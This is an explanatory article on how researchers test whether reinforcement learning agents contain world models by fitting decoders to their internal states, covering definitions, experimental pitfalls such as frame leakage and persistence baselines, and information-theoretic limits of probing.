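# Testing reinforcement learning agents for world models by decoding their internal states

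## What it would mean for an agent to have a world model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent acts on an environment, such as a chessboard, a video game, or a building full of obstacles. A world model is, roughly, the agent's internal representation of that environment and how it changes. Reward depends only on what happens in the environment, so an agent that has only learned good habits may earn as much reward as one with an accurate model. Whether a particular trained agent has a world model is therefore an empirical question. Researchers usually investigate it by training a second, much smaller model to predict facts about the environment from the numbers inside the agent's network.

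Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It distinguishes researchers who mainly mean a representation that makes sense of the present situation from those who mainly mean a way to predict how it will unfold. Anyone testing for a world model has to choose between these definitions, because evidence that an agent represents its present situation can easily be mistaken for evidence that it can predict what happens next.

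### The agent and its environment

At each time step, the environment is in some state, and the agent receives an observation that reveals all or part of that environment state. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what lies in front of it. The agent could see the same image of a door from many different places, and each may require a different action, so it needs memory. Its network combines the new observation with what it has carried over from earlier steps. The resulting activations (the numbers that the network's units output at that step, memory included) are the agent's internal state. Many authors write "state" for both the internal and the environment state, which is confusing only when the agent doesn't observe everything.

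The agent's policy is the rule that turns its internal state into an action, or into probabilities over actions. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. The environment's dynamics, written P(s'|s,a), give the probability that the next environment state is s' when the current one is s and the agent takes action a. The state s must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. The dynamics cover every action available in every state, including actions the agent would never choose.

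Because reward may arrive long after the action that caused it, many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the expected total reward from a given state onward under the current policy. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value is the expected sum of the next reward, γ times the one after it, γ² times the one after that, and so on.

In a toy environment, a ball moves one cell per step along a row of cells numbered 0 to 9 and turns back at the ends. Predicting its next move requires both its position and its direction, since a ball in cell 4 may be on its way to 3 or to 5. Ten cells and two directions would give 20 combinations, but a ball in cell 9 can only be heading left and a ball in cell 0 only right, which leaves 18 states. The ball cycles through all 18 in order. The dynamics are deterministic, so with probability 1, (4, right)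 leads to (5, right) and (8, right) leads to (9, left).

In one version, the agent observes both position and direction, so the observation is the environment state. In the other, it observes only position and has to get the direction from memory. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 each time the ball arrives in cell 9, with γ = 0.9. If the ball is in cell 8 and heading right, it arrives on the next step, and the value of that state is about 1.18. If it is heading left, it needs 17 steps, and the value is about 0.22. The agent that observes only position gets the same observation in both cases, so it can value them correctly only if its internal state retains information from earlier steps.

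So far the ball moves the same way whatever the agent does, so P(s'|s,a) is the same for every a. Adding one action, "hold", which keeps the ball in its cell for one step without changing its direction, makes the next state depend on the action. Now (4, right) leads to (5, right) if the agent lets the ball roll and to (4, right) if the agent holds it.

### Models by design and models as by-products

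Some agents, called model-based, contain a model of the environment because their designers gave them a module for it. A well-known example is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero has three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs the next hidden state and an immediate reward. The third, the prediction function, outputs a policy and a value for any hidden state. Before each move, a tree search applies these functions to hypothetical sequences of actions, with 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi using what it had learned in place of the games' rules, which AlphaZero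 was given.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, an agent that uses its world model mainly for training. One network compresses the sensory input and learns to predict the next compressed representation, given the action. A critic network estimates values and an actor network chooses actions, and both learn from trajectories that the world model generates. When the agent acts in the actual environment, the actor picks each action without searching ahead. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, which also learns its behaviour inside a learned model.

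These agents still have to be examined, even if one of their modules is labeled a "world model". MuZero's training objective covers only reward, policy and value, and Schrittwieser and colleagues state that nothing requires its hidden state to match the true state of the environment. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) formally defines a faithful model and finds that DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, another model-based agent, can earn high reward on simple control tasks while their models' predictions go wrong within a few steps. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) uses decoders to examine IRIS and DIAMOND, two systems whose sole purpose is to simulate Atari games.

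Model-free agents have no such module. They learn a policy, a value function or both directly from experience, and if one of them has a world model, the model arose as a by-product of learning to earn reward. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest early case. The agents had to reach a point, specified by its coordinates, in virtual copies of houses they had never been in. They were "blind" and sensed only how far they had moved and turned. Their network had no component for mapping, and they earned reward for getting closer to the goal and reaching it. They reached the goal about 95% of the time, and the researchers could recover maps of the surrounding free space from the agents' memory.

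A more surprising by-product is planning, which textbooks associate with model-based agents such as MuZero. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can make the puzzle unsolvable with one wrong push. From the agent's internal state, they could read the direction in which it would later push a box off each square. Theory gives some reason to expect such findings, since *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends a proof that agents able to reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of their environment. The proof does not cover agents with a single narrow task.

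### Why look inside, and with what

The instrument in most of this work is a decoder: a small model that researchers train to output a chosen quantity from an agent's internal states. They first freeze the agent, so that its network no longer learns. Then they let it act, record its internal state at each step along with the true value of the quantity, fit the decoder to part of the record and check it on the rest. A linear decoder, often called a probe, does no more than multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The blind navigators had no collision sensor, yet a linear classifier on their internal states could tell whether the last action had ended in a collision, with 98% accuracy on held-out data where guessing would give 50%. (DreamerV3 has a component that its designers also call a decoder. That one is part of the agent and learns along with it to reconstruct the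 sensory input.)

Decoding an agent's internal states would be unnecessary if its score revealed what its network represents. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, tested whether it does. He built tasks around hidden finite automata, simple machines that move from one state to another as symbols arrive. The agent saw the symbols but not the automaton's state, chose about half of the symbols itself, and earned a reward only if the automaton ended in an accepting state. Since Allchin knew the true state at every step, he could measure reward and decodability separately. One group of tasks used automata in which no symbol sends two different states to the same successor. On 86 of 103 such automata, the trained agent failed the probe for the state, although its architecture was capable of representing it. Most of these agents also earned little reward, so the score gave some evidence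 of whether the network represented the state, but a few earned high reward despite failing the probe.

Such a gap matters once conditions change. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect driving directions between points in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, when its performance collapsed. The model had learned many local rules but no consistent street map, and its ordinary scores did not reveal this. The same worry applies directly to reinforcement learning agents, though a language model that gives directions is not quite one. Decoding an agent's internal states also has a more practical use, because an observer who can tell which way a Sokoban agent will push a box several moves from now can learn about a mistake while there is still time to prevent it.

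### Three claims

"The agent has a world model" can mean at least three things. Each is a stronger claim than the one before and needs its own evidence.

- The *state claim*: the agent's internal state encodes the environment state. For the ball, some simple function of the activations gives its position and direction.
- The *dynamics claim*: the internal state also encodes how actions change the environment state. The network represents that (4, right) becomes (5, right) if the ball rolls and stays (4, right) if the agent holds it, even if the agent's policy never holds the ball there.
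- The *use claim*: the agent uses this encoding to choose its actions. If someone altered the encoding, the agent's behaviour would change to match.

In its full sense, a world model requires both the state claim and the dynamics claim. The model affects behaviour only if the use claim also holds. Some of these claims could be true of a network without the others. For example, a network could track the ball perfectly but contain nothing about the effect of holding it. It could also carry the direction in activations that no later layer uses.

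Real findings often fall between these claims. The collision classifier of Wijmans and colleagues supports only the state claim. They also took the memory of an agent that had finished its route and copied it into a second agent, which then made the same journey far more efficiently and took shortcuts the first had missed. The stored information plainly affected behaviour, which bears on the use claim. But the transplant moved the whole memory, so it does not show that the decodable map was the part that helped.

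### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) is the most careful attempt to define the weakest of these senses. It starts with a world W and an observation function α that turns the world into the network's input X. It then splits the network's computation into f₁, which maps X to the internal state Z, and f₂, which maps Z to the output Y. In the paper's example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is the real living room, α is the camera, Y is the set of motor commands, and the candidate world model M is the robot's place on a floor plan.

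Z contains the world model M if there are two functions, φ from W to M and g from Z to M, such that

φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In words, the definition requires two routes from the living room to the floor plan to agree, at least approximately. The first describes the room directly, using φ. The second passes through the camera and the first half of the network, then uses g to read the floor plan from the internal state. Both φ and g must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance, such as linear functions for g. Otherwise the definition would be empty, because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the floor plan itself. In the ball example, φ gives the ball's position and direction, and g is a decoder.

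Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no comparably simple function recovers M from the input. In the ball example, this condition fails when the agent observes both position and direction, because the observation already contains everything in M. When the agent observes only position, direction can meet the condition, depending on what counts as the input. If the input X includes the previous observation and the agent never holds the ball, the current cell minus the previous one, a linear function of the input, gives the direction in 16 of the 18 states. The exceptions are the two end cells, where position alone determines the direction.

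A world model is *emergent* only if no simple function recovers M from the output. If the task were to announce the ball's position, finding that position inside the network would be unsurprising. A world model is *causal* if some varying aspect of the output depends on M. One example is a language model trained on product reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable. The model wrote negative text when researchers fixed that unit at one value and positive text when they fixed it at another.

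The basic definition covers the state claim, and the first two extra conditions keep that claim from being confirmed too easily. The causal condition partly covers the use claim, but only for the encoded state: an agent that presses hold whenever its network encodes "cell 9" would satisfy it without representing what holding does. The definition doesn't cover the dynamics claim. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the effects of actions to future work, which is reasonable because they wanted criteria that experimenters could already apply.

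Other definitions are stricter. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) requires an internal state that summarises more than the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts what comes next, and reflects the consequences of the agent's actions. By that standard, the ball agent's network would have to encode (4, right) and also update that encoding differently depending on whether the ball rolls or the agent holds it.

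## How a decoder experiment is run

Evidence for any of these claims usually begins with a decoder fitted to a frozen agent's internal states. Each step of the procedure involves a choice that can change the decoder's score even though the agent stays the same. Much of the recent work on these choices studies world models trained only to predict, without reward. Researchers decode these models the same way they decode reinforcement learning agents, so the studies are a good guide to method but weak evidence about what reward training produces.

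### Recording the frozen agent

The researchers let the frozen agent act for many episodes (complete runs, such as single games). They save each internal state together with the action and the true environment state, which they usually take from the simulator. For example, *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* used 10,000 frames per game for the Atari simulators IRIS and DIAMOND and took the true positions of the ball and paddle from the game's memory.

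The agent's policy determines what the record contains. If the ball agent never holds the ball in cell 4, the record has no example of holding it there, so it can't be used to train or test a decoder on what would follow.

A network has many layers, so the researchers also have to choose which activations to save. This choice made a large difference in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025), which studied a six-layer transformer trained on records of goal-directed behaviour in a grid world. The target was the subgoal behind the behaviour, which the records didn't state. Linear probes were right about 30% of the time in the early layers and about 50% from roughly the middle onward. Accuracy fell again close to the output once the network had trained for long enough.

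DIAMOND varies even more from layer to layer. The usual score here is R-squared, the share of a quantity's variance that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse. For the ball's horizontal position in the game Breakout, linear probes scored as low as -1.45 in DIAMOND's early layers and 0.81 at its narrowest point, in the middle. In IRIS, they scored about 0.85 at every transformer layer. Testing only DIAMOND's first layers would have suggested that it doesn't keep a record of the ball's position. If researchers try every layer and report the best score, that score is likely to be a little too high, because it is the best of many noisy ones. They can avoid this by choosing the layer on one part of the held-out data and reporting the score on another.

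### Choosing what to decode

The target can be the current environment state, the next state, the difference between the two, or the state k steps ahead. The table gives each target for an example in which a ball in cell 4 is heading right and the agent lets it roll.

| Target | Value for the ball | Claim that a good score can support |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | Cell 4, heading right | State claim |
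| Next state | Cell 5, heading right | State claim; dynamics claim only with varied actions |
| Change in state | One cell to the right | State claim; dynamics claim only with varied actions |
| State 6 steps ahead | Cell 8, heading left | State claim; dynamics claim only with varied actions |

When the ball always rolls, its next state follows from its current one. A decoder that receives an encoding of (4, right) can then learn from its own training data that (5, right) comes next, even if the agent's network encodes only the present. Decoding the last three targets therefore supports the dynamics claim only if the agent sometimes rolls and sometimes holds the ball in the same state, and the prediction changes with the action.

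A longer horizon makes it harder for a simple decoder to work out the answer by itself. To predict the state six steps ahead, it would have to account for the turn at cell 9. But that state also depends on what the agent does before then, so the decoder may score well because the agent's internal state encodes its own intentions. None of the four targets can test the use claim, because decoding can show only that the information is present.

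A decoder's input matters as much as its output. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) specifies both for each of its decoders. One estimates the current environment state from a single internal state. Another receives two consecutive internal states and estimates the action between them, so it infers a past action rather than predicting a future event. A third receives an internal state and an action and estimates the reward. The experiment also shows that a decoder's score on the current state can be a poor guide to task performance. In a block-pushing task, four versions of a world model scored 0.89 or 0.90 on the state, but their success rates ranged from 49% to 93%.

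How the researchers represent the target also matters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider fitted a separate decoder to each coordinate of the environment state, so that good accuracy on an easy coordinate couldn't mask poor accuracy on a hard one. For angles, they decoded the sine and cosine. Angles of 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, but a decoder that output degrees would incur a huge error for confusing them.

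### Choosing the decoder

A linear decoder is the strictest common choice, and the usual alternative is a small multilayer network. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used both; their network had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. The two kinds of decoder can give very different results. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout scored -0.27 and a small multilayer network scored 0.91. The position was clearly recoverable from that layer, but not as a weighted sum of its activations. It is harder to say how much of the higher score is due to the layer and how much to the more powerful decoder.

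A decoder can also fail because it has too few training examples. In *PhyLatent* (2026), a linear decoder for the state of a cube-moving task scored 0.27 on one world model when trained on 1% of the data and 0.74 when trained on all of it. On a second world model, its score rose from 0.61 to 0.87. The gap between the two models shrank from 0.34 to 0.13 as the data grew, which a comparison at a single data size would not have shown.

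Some decoders are spatially local. If a network keeps its activations in a grid that matches the layout of the environment, a decoder can use the activations at one position to predict a fact about the corresponding square. Bush and colleagues decoded their Sokoban agent this way. Because such a decoder can't combine activations from across the board, a correct answer also indicates where the network holds the information.

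Other decoders produce an image of the environment. Their output is easy to inspect but hard to score, because a decoder with many weights can learn what a typical scene looks like and fill in details that the internal state lacks. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, used image decoders for illustration and measured with two-layer networks. They studied a stack of world models in which each level predicts further ahead than the one below. In one environment, an agent shared four rooms with a distractor that occasionally teleported. In images decoded from the higher levels, the distractor faded while the agent stayed visible. The two-layer networks' error likewise rose for the distractor's position and stayed low for the agent's.

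A question-answering decoder takes a question as an extra input, so one decoder can test for many facts. Das and colleagues attached a decoder of this kind to their exploring agents.

### Reusing a decoder on other layers

All these decoders learn from examples of the quantity they are meant to find, so it is unclear how much of the result comes from the decoder rather than the network. In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this problem by training a decoder at one stage of a network and applying it unchanged at others.

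The test case was the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes at each step according to fixed rules. The network received a starting grid and had to output the grid a few steps later. It consisted of an encoder, a block of layers that ran several times in succession, and a decoder that turned the final activations into a grid. It was not trained to output the grids in between. After training, the researchers fed the intermediate activations into the decoder and checked whether it produced those grids.

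A decoded grid counted as a match if at least 95% of its cells were correct, and a score of 1 meant that every intermediate grid appeared. Networks that had learned the task and ran once per game step averaged 1.00 with two steps, 0.99 with three and 0.93 with four. Repeating the starting grid would not have produced such scores, because about 45% of cells change on the first step if half are alive at random. The networks also learned the intermediate grids before the final one. In the three-step version, the second and third grids became accurate about 5,500 and 2,800 training steps before the fourth.

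This is good evidence that those networks simulated the game step by step, since the decoder had never trained on an intermediate grid. However, the researchers had trained the encoder and decoder together to reproduce the starting grid, which pushed the network towards a format the decoder could read. Without that extra training, the three-step score fell to 0.56. When the steps did not share weights, it fell to 0.40.

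Wichers and colleagues also tried the idea on a larger, AlphaZero-style network trained on chess, but it did not work. They left the network's weights unchanged, fitted a decoder to its first and last shared layers, and then applied the decoder to the layers between to look for future positions. The decoded boards often looked like the current position with pieces added or missing at random. Some layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently. The network may not represent future positions, or it may represent them in a format that this decoder can't read. Failures are therefore hard to interpret when a decoder is reused in this way, although a success can be strong evidence that the network represents future positions.

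### Training the decoder without training the agent

Training a decoder means adjusting its weights to reduce its error, using gradients that measure how the error would change with each weight. If the decoder is still connected to the agent, gradients can flow back and change the agent's network too. The agent would then learn to make the target easy to decode, and a good score would show only that this extra training had worked. Researchers prevent this by blocking gradients at the internal state or by training the decoder on saved activations.

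An early forum proposal by the user Stuart_Armstrong, *Force neural nets to use models, then detect these*, suggested deliberately making a network use a model before looking for it. He wanted to study mental models in artificial agents before attempting the same with humans. He suggested training a game-playing network to also answer questions, such as how many spaceships are on the screen, while pressing it to stay simple so that it might use the same categories for both tasks. Alternatively, the network could pass advice to a second player that understood only a fixed set of features. Researchers would then look for the model inside the network with tools that visualise what individual units respond to.

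Armstrong's post only describes a plan; he trained no network and measured nothing. Neither he nor the commenters proposed a control condition such as an untrained network. The closest thing to a control was his plan to change the agent's architecture and see whether the findings still held, which would test how general they were but not whether the extra questions had created the world model.

Two comments raised problems that later experiments had to face. One commenter objected that counting the spaceships on the screen requires only pattern recognition, whereas a model should predict the future. The commenter suggested searching for units whose activity predicts the later activity of other units, and Armstrong replied that he might use the idea. A second commenter expected agents that learn only a policy to lack good models of their environment. In CartPole, a standard task in which a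 cart balances a pole, the same policy works for a range of masses, so the policy can't reveal the exact mass. A decoder could test this expectation by trying to recover the mass from the agent's internal states.

### Splitting the data by episode

If the decoder is tested on a random 20% of the recorded frames and trained on the rest, it can do well by matching test frames to nearly identical frames in the training data. This is because consecutive frames differ very little, and a test frame from the middle of an episode has a 96% chance of having at least one of its immediate neighbours in the training data.

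Suppose the ball's weight differs between episodes but affects nothing the agent observes. The background's shade of grey also differs between episodes and is unrelated to the weight. The agent's internal state therefore contains no information about the weight of a new ball. But if the researchers split the data by frame, so that training and test frames come from the same episodes, a flexible decoder can learn which shade goes with which weight and recover the weight in almost every held-out frame. If they hold out whole episodes, the shades are new and the decoder fails, as it should.

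In *Frozen in a Frame*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied world models that encode one still image at a time. Without motion blur, a still image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving, so its encoding shouldn't reveal velocity. Yet an early version of their velocity test, which split the data by frame, gave an R-squared of about 0.86. They traced this score to leakage between adjacent frames and split the data by episode instead. On the published weights of LeWorldModel, in four environments, linear decoders then scored about zero on velocity, while decoders for position scored 0.94 to 0.98.

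*LITcoder* (2025) found that leakage also inflates scores for models that predict brain recordings, where shuffling likewise puts neighbouring moments on both sides of the split. Random splits are still in use. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026) split 20,000 individual frames at random for its position decoder, and acknowledges that the result doesn't measure generalisation to new episodes.

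Error bars also need to account for which episode each frame came from, since a thousand frames from one episode contain much less information than a thousand frames from different episodes. In *Prediction or Persistence?*, Maheshwari (2026) calculated the uncertainty of some video-prediction scores by resampling whole videos instead of individual trials, and one margin of error more than doubled.

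### Scoring against a copy of the present

On the held-out episodes, the researchers compare each true value y with the decoder's output ŷ and calculate

R² = 1 − E[(y − ŷ)²] / Var(y),

where E is the average over the held-out data and Var is the variance. Some papers report the fraction on the right by itself. Zhang, Terver and colleagues do so in *H-JEPA*, and call it normalised error. It is near 0 for an accurate decoder and near 1 for one that guesses the mean.

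The fraction can be tiny for a prediction that involves no foresight. Let s be the current state and s′ the next one, and suppose the prediction is simply that nothing will change. Then y is s′ and ŷ is s, which gives

R² = 1 − E[(s′ − s)²] / Var(s′).

The persistence baseline predicts the next state by copying the present one. If the state has a variance of 100 and changes by a mean square of 1 per step, this baseline has an R² of 1 − 1/100 = 0.99. A decoder with an R² of 0.97 on the next state would be worse than copying, despite its high score.

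When the target is the change, s′ − s, the same prediction of no change means ŷ = 0, and its score is

R² = 1 − E[(s′ − s)²] / Var(s′ − s).

If the average change is zero, the two quantities in the fraction are equal and the score is 0. If the state tends to drift in one direction, the variance is smaller than the mean square and the score is negative. Suppose a decoder recovers the current state perfectly and also accounts for half the variance of the change. It scores 0.5 on the change but 0.995 on the next state, barely above the 0.99 for copying the current state.

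The toy ball's position has a variance of about 6.9 and changes by one cell at each step, so copying the current position as the prediction scores 0.86 one step ahead. Nine steps ahead, the ball is at the mirror image of its current position, and copying scores -3. Eighteen steps ahead, the ball is back where it started, and copying scores 1. A longer horizon therefore doesn't always make the test harder, and this persistence baseline needs recalculating for each horizon. *DeltaWAM* (2026), which predicts the features of future images for robot control, compares its predictions with copying at every horizon it displays and beats copying at all of them.

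Maheshwari tested several video models on 27,000 trials in which they had to pick the true continuation of a clip from 11 candidates. Each model was compared with a baseline version that skipped the prediction step and picked the candidate most similar to the clip. The largest V-JEPA 2 model was right in 43.7% of trials and its baseline in 39.6%, while guessing would give 9.1%. For the newer V-JEPA 2.1, the figures were 73.6% and 44.4%, so its prediction step contributed far more. At a horizon of one second, a smaller V-JEPA 2 model did worse than its baseline, with 45.2% against 50.0%.

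The choice of error measure can also favour copying. *When Should a World Model Move?* (2026) proves that under absolute error, "no change" is the best guess whenever a rise and a fall each have a probability of at most one half. If the ball moves one cell right with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays put, the best guess is a move of 0.4 cells under squared error but zero under absolute error. A decoder trained on absolute error would then predict no change even if the agent's internal state encoded the probability exactly.

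### Decoding changes

One response is to have the decoder predict the change between states rather than the next state. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) did this for a robot-control model in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, because successfully decoding the next state would have been trivial. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such changes in both training and testing a world model in *Delta-JEPA*.

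Delta-JEPA encodes each image as a list of numbers and learns to predict the next encoding from the current one and the action. With this objective alone, a network could make perfect predictions by encoding every image identically, which would be useless. To prevent this, the researchers added a component that has to recover the action from the difference between two successive encodings. If all the encodings were the same, the difference would be zero and the action couldn't be recovered. This component is a decoder, but its gradients also train the encoder, so its success isn't evidence of what the encoder would have learned without it.

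To answer that question, they froze the encoder and fitted new decoders, splitting the data by trajectory. One set of decoders estimated the environment state from a single encoding, and the other estimated the change in state from the difference between two encodings. The table gives the correlation between the linear decoders' outputs and the true values in Two-Room, a task where an agent moves between two rooms.

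| World model | Position | Change in position |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 0.960 | 0.813 |
| Sub-JEPA | 0.907 | 0.674 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.950 | 0.765 |
| Delta-JEPA | 0.998 | 0.992 |

The four models score similarly when position is decoded, but they differ clearly when the change in position is decoded. Part of Delta-JEPA's lead probably comes from being trained to make its encodings reveal the action. In Two-Room an action moves the agent, so this is close to learning to reveal the change in position. In a block-pushing task, however, LeWorldModel's encodings gave a better linear estimate of the block's movement (0.966 against 0.927), even though Delta-JEPA succeeded more often (89% against 85%).

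These decoders receive the encodings from before and after the change, so they measure a change that has already happened. A forecast would use only the earlier encoding and the action. Zhang, Wang and colleagues came closer to testing forecasts in a separate experiment on Delta-JEPA's prediction step. For each of 512 starting points in Two-Room, they varied only the final action. Delta-JEPA's predictions moved in clearly different directions for different actions, whereas LeWorldModel's largely overlapped. This is evidence that Delta-JEPA's predictions depend on the action, which the dynamics claim requires, but the experiment did not compare those predictions with what each action would have caused.

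## Why a decoder can succeed when the agent knows nothing

A decoder that receives a frozen agent's internal state and action could predict the next environment state almost perfectly on new episodes, and clearly beat the persistence baseline, even if the agent had learned nothing. Such a result therefore doesn't show that the agent has learned the dynamics.

1. The observation and the action fix the probabilities of the next state. This is true whenever the observation reveals the whole environment state s, because the dynamics P(s'|s,a) depend on nothing except s and a.
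2. The network keeps its input recoverable. If different observations always produce different internal states, then each internal state corresponds to just one observation, and the internal state and the action also fix the probabilities of the next state.
3. The decoder is flexible enough, and has enough data, to learn the rule that leads from a state and an action to the next state.

When all three hold, the decoder succeeds regardless of what the agent has learned. Its training examples pair a state and an action with the state that followed, which is the same data anyone would use to learn the dynamics from scratch. A good score therefore shows that the decoder has learned the dynamics, but not whether the agent has.

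A flexible decoder can recover a fact from an agent that knows nothing if the observation determines that fact and the agent's internal states keep different observations distinct. The first condition fails when the observation leaves out something relevant, so decoding hidden variables can avoid this problem. The second is easy to satisfy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) explains why, using BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a long list of numbers. Even if BERT picked those lists at random, the probability that two would coincide would be zero. An untrained agent will usually keep its observations distinct for the same reason. Training can make a network discard details that don't affect reward, and then no decoder can recover them, so a flexible decoder's failure can be more informative than its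 success.

Most of the theory of decoders comes from research on language models, where the third premise has long been familiar. Hewitt and Liang, quoted by Pimentel and colleagues, wrote that an expressive enough decoder, given enough data, "could learn any task". In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) replaced the weights of the language model GPT-2 with random ones, erasing everything it had learned. A small neural network trained on its internal states still identified the part of speech of 47.9% of words, compared with 12.6% for always guessing the most common one. The decoder itself had learned about grammar, using the information about the words that the random network passed on. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, draws the usual conclusion that a decoder's accuracy is uninformative without a baseline.

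### A lookup table for the ball

In the version of the toy environment where the agent observes both position and direction, the decoder can be a table with 18 rows, one for each state. Someone watches the ball and writes the next state beside each current one: (5, right) beside (4, right), (9, left) beside (8, right), and so on. One cycle of 18 steps fills the table. The table then gives the correct next state every time, even though the experiment involves no agent.

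Holding out whole episodes doesn't expose the problem, because a new episode contains the same 18 states. The table has captured the dynamics, and its perfect score is genuine rather than a result of leakage.

An agent with random weights turns the 18 observations into 18 different lists of activations. These lists replace the states in the table's left-hand column, and nothing else changes. An agent with a detailed model of the ball would also produce 18 different lists. The validation error is zero with either agent or with no agent, so it is not evidence that a particular agent knows anything about the ball.

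Any test of the dynamics claim needs varied actions, but they don't solve this problem. With the "hold" action, the table has 36 rows, and a record in which someone both rolls and holds the ball in every state fills them all.

Most environments have far too many states for a table, so the decoder has to be a neural network that generalises from the states in its training data to similar ones. How much of the dynamics it can learn by itself then depends on how difficult they are. A small network could probably learn from a few hundred examples that a freely moving ball's next position is its current position plus its velocity. It would have much more trouble predicting where a dozen colliding balls will be after fifty steps, so the decoder's own learning would be a less likely explanation for a good score on that target.

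### The data processing inequality

One might hope to separate the two agents by measuring how much information their internal states contain about what comes next. Information theory rules this out. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X be the agent's history of observations and earlier actions, Z the internal state that the network computes from it, A the current action and S′ the next environment state. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, then gives

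I(S′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; X, A).

Processing can lose information about the environment but cannot add any. For the ball that always rolls, the next state is one of 18 equally common possibilities, an uncertainty of log₂ 18, or about 4.17 bits. An observation of position and direction removes all of this uncertainty. The random agent's internal state does too, so training could not improve on it. If the agent observes only position, the current observation provides about 3.28 bits, and memory can supply the remaining 0.89 from the history.

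What an agent gains from watching the ball for a million steps is stored in its weights, which determine how it computes Z from X. Mutual information doesn't measure this gain because it is defined using the true probabilities, as if an ideal decoder already had the rules of the ball's motion built in. For such a decoder, an internal state that explicitly encodes the next move is no more useful than one that only identifies the current state.

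Pimentel and colleagues applied the same reasoning to BERT. If BERT produces a different list of numbers for every sentence, each list contains exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence does. They concluded that looking for grammar inside BERT is "nonsensical" when only the amount of information counts, because the answer is known in advance. They suggested that researchers instead define precisely how easy the information is to extract, and left that task to others. "Encodes the dynamics" likewise can't just refer to the amount of information in the internal state, so the three measures below take its form into account.

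### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) defines information relative to an observer with limited abilities. The motivating example is an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader without the key can use only the plain text. Decryption therefore creates usable information, even though it can't create information in the ordinary sense.

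To make this precise, choose a family V of permitted decoders, each of which outputs probabilities for the target Y. Then define

H_V(Y|Z) = the lowest average of −log f[z](y) that any decoder f in V can reach,

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average when the decoder receives no input. The quantity −log f[z](y) is large when the decoder gave a low probability to what actually happened. Usable information is therefore the improvement in the best permitted decoder's predictions when it can see the internal state.

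If V contains every possible function, I_V is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear functions that predict a mean with a fixed spread around it, Xu and colleagues show that I_V equals R-squared times the variance of Y. A linear decoder's R-squared is therefore a measure of usable information.

If the ball's direction is coded as −1 for left and +1 for right, its next position is exactly its current position plus its direction, so a linear decoder that receives the observation scores 1 on next position. The next direction equals the current one except when the ball is about to arrive in an end cell. A weighted sum of position and direction can't express that exception, so the best linear decoder scores 0.72 on next direction.

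Suppose the agent's network has computed the turn and one of its units holds the next direction. A linear decoder that receives this unit scores 1. The network has added no information, but it has done part of the computation that linear decoders can't do, so the usable information increases. A network can also reduce usable information while preserving total information. If it numbered the 18 states arbitrarily from 1 to 18 and kept only that number, it would preserve the full 4.17 bits, but a linear decoder's score on the next direction would average about 0.06 over all possible numberings. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes how a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

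### Conditional probing

Usable information suggests a test. Fit one decoder to the internal state and another to the observation, and see whether the internal state scores higher. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this can go wrong when the internal state contains only what the observation lacks. They propose giving the observation to both decoders. With B for the baseline input, here the observation, the measure is

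score of a decoder on [B, Z] − score of a decoder on [B, 0],

where the 0 is a placeholder that carries no information. With a suitable score, this estimates the conditional usable information

I_V(Z → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, Z).

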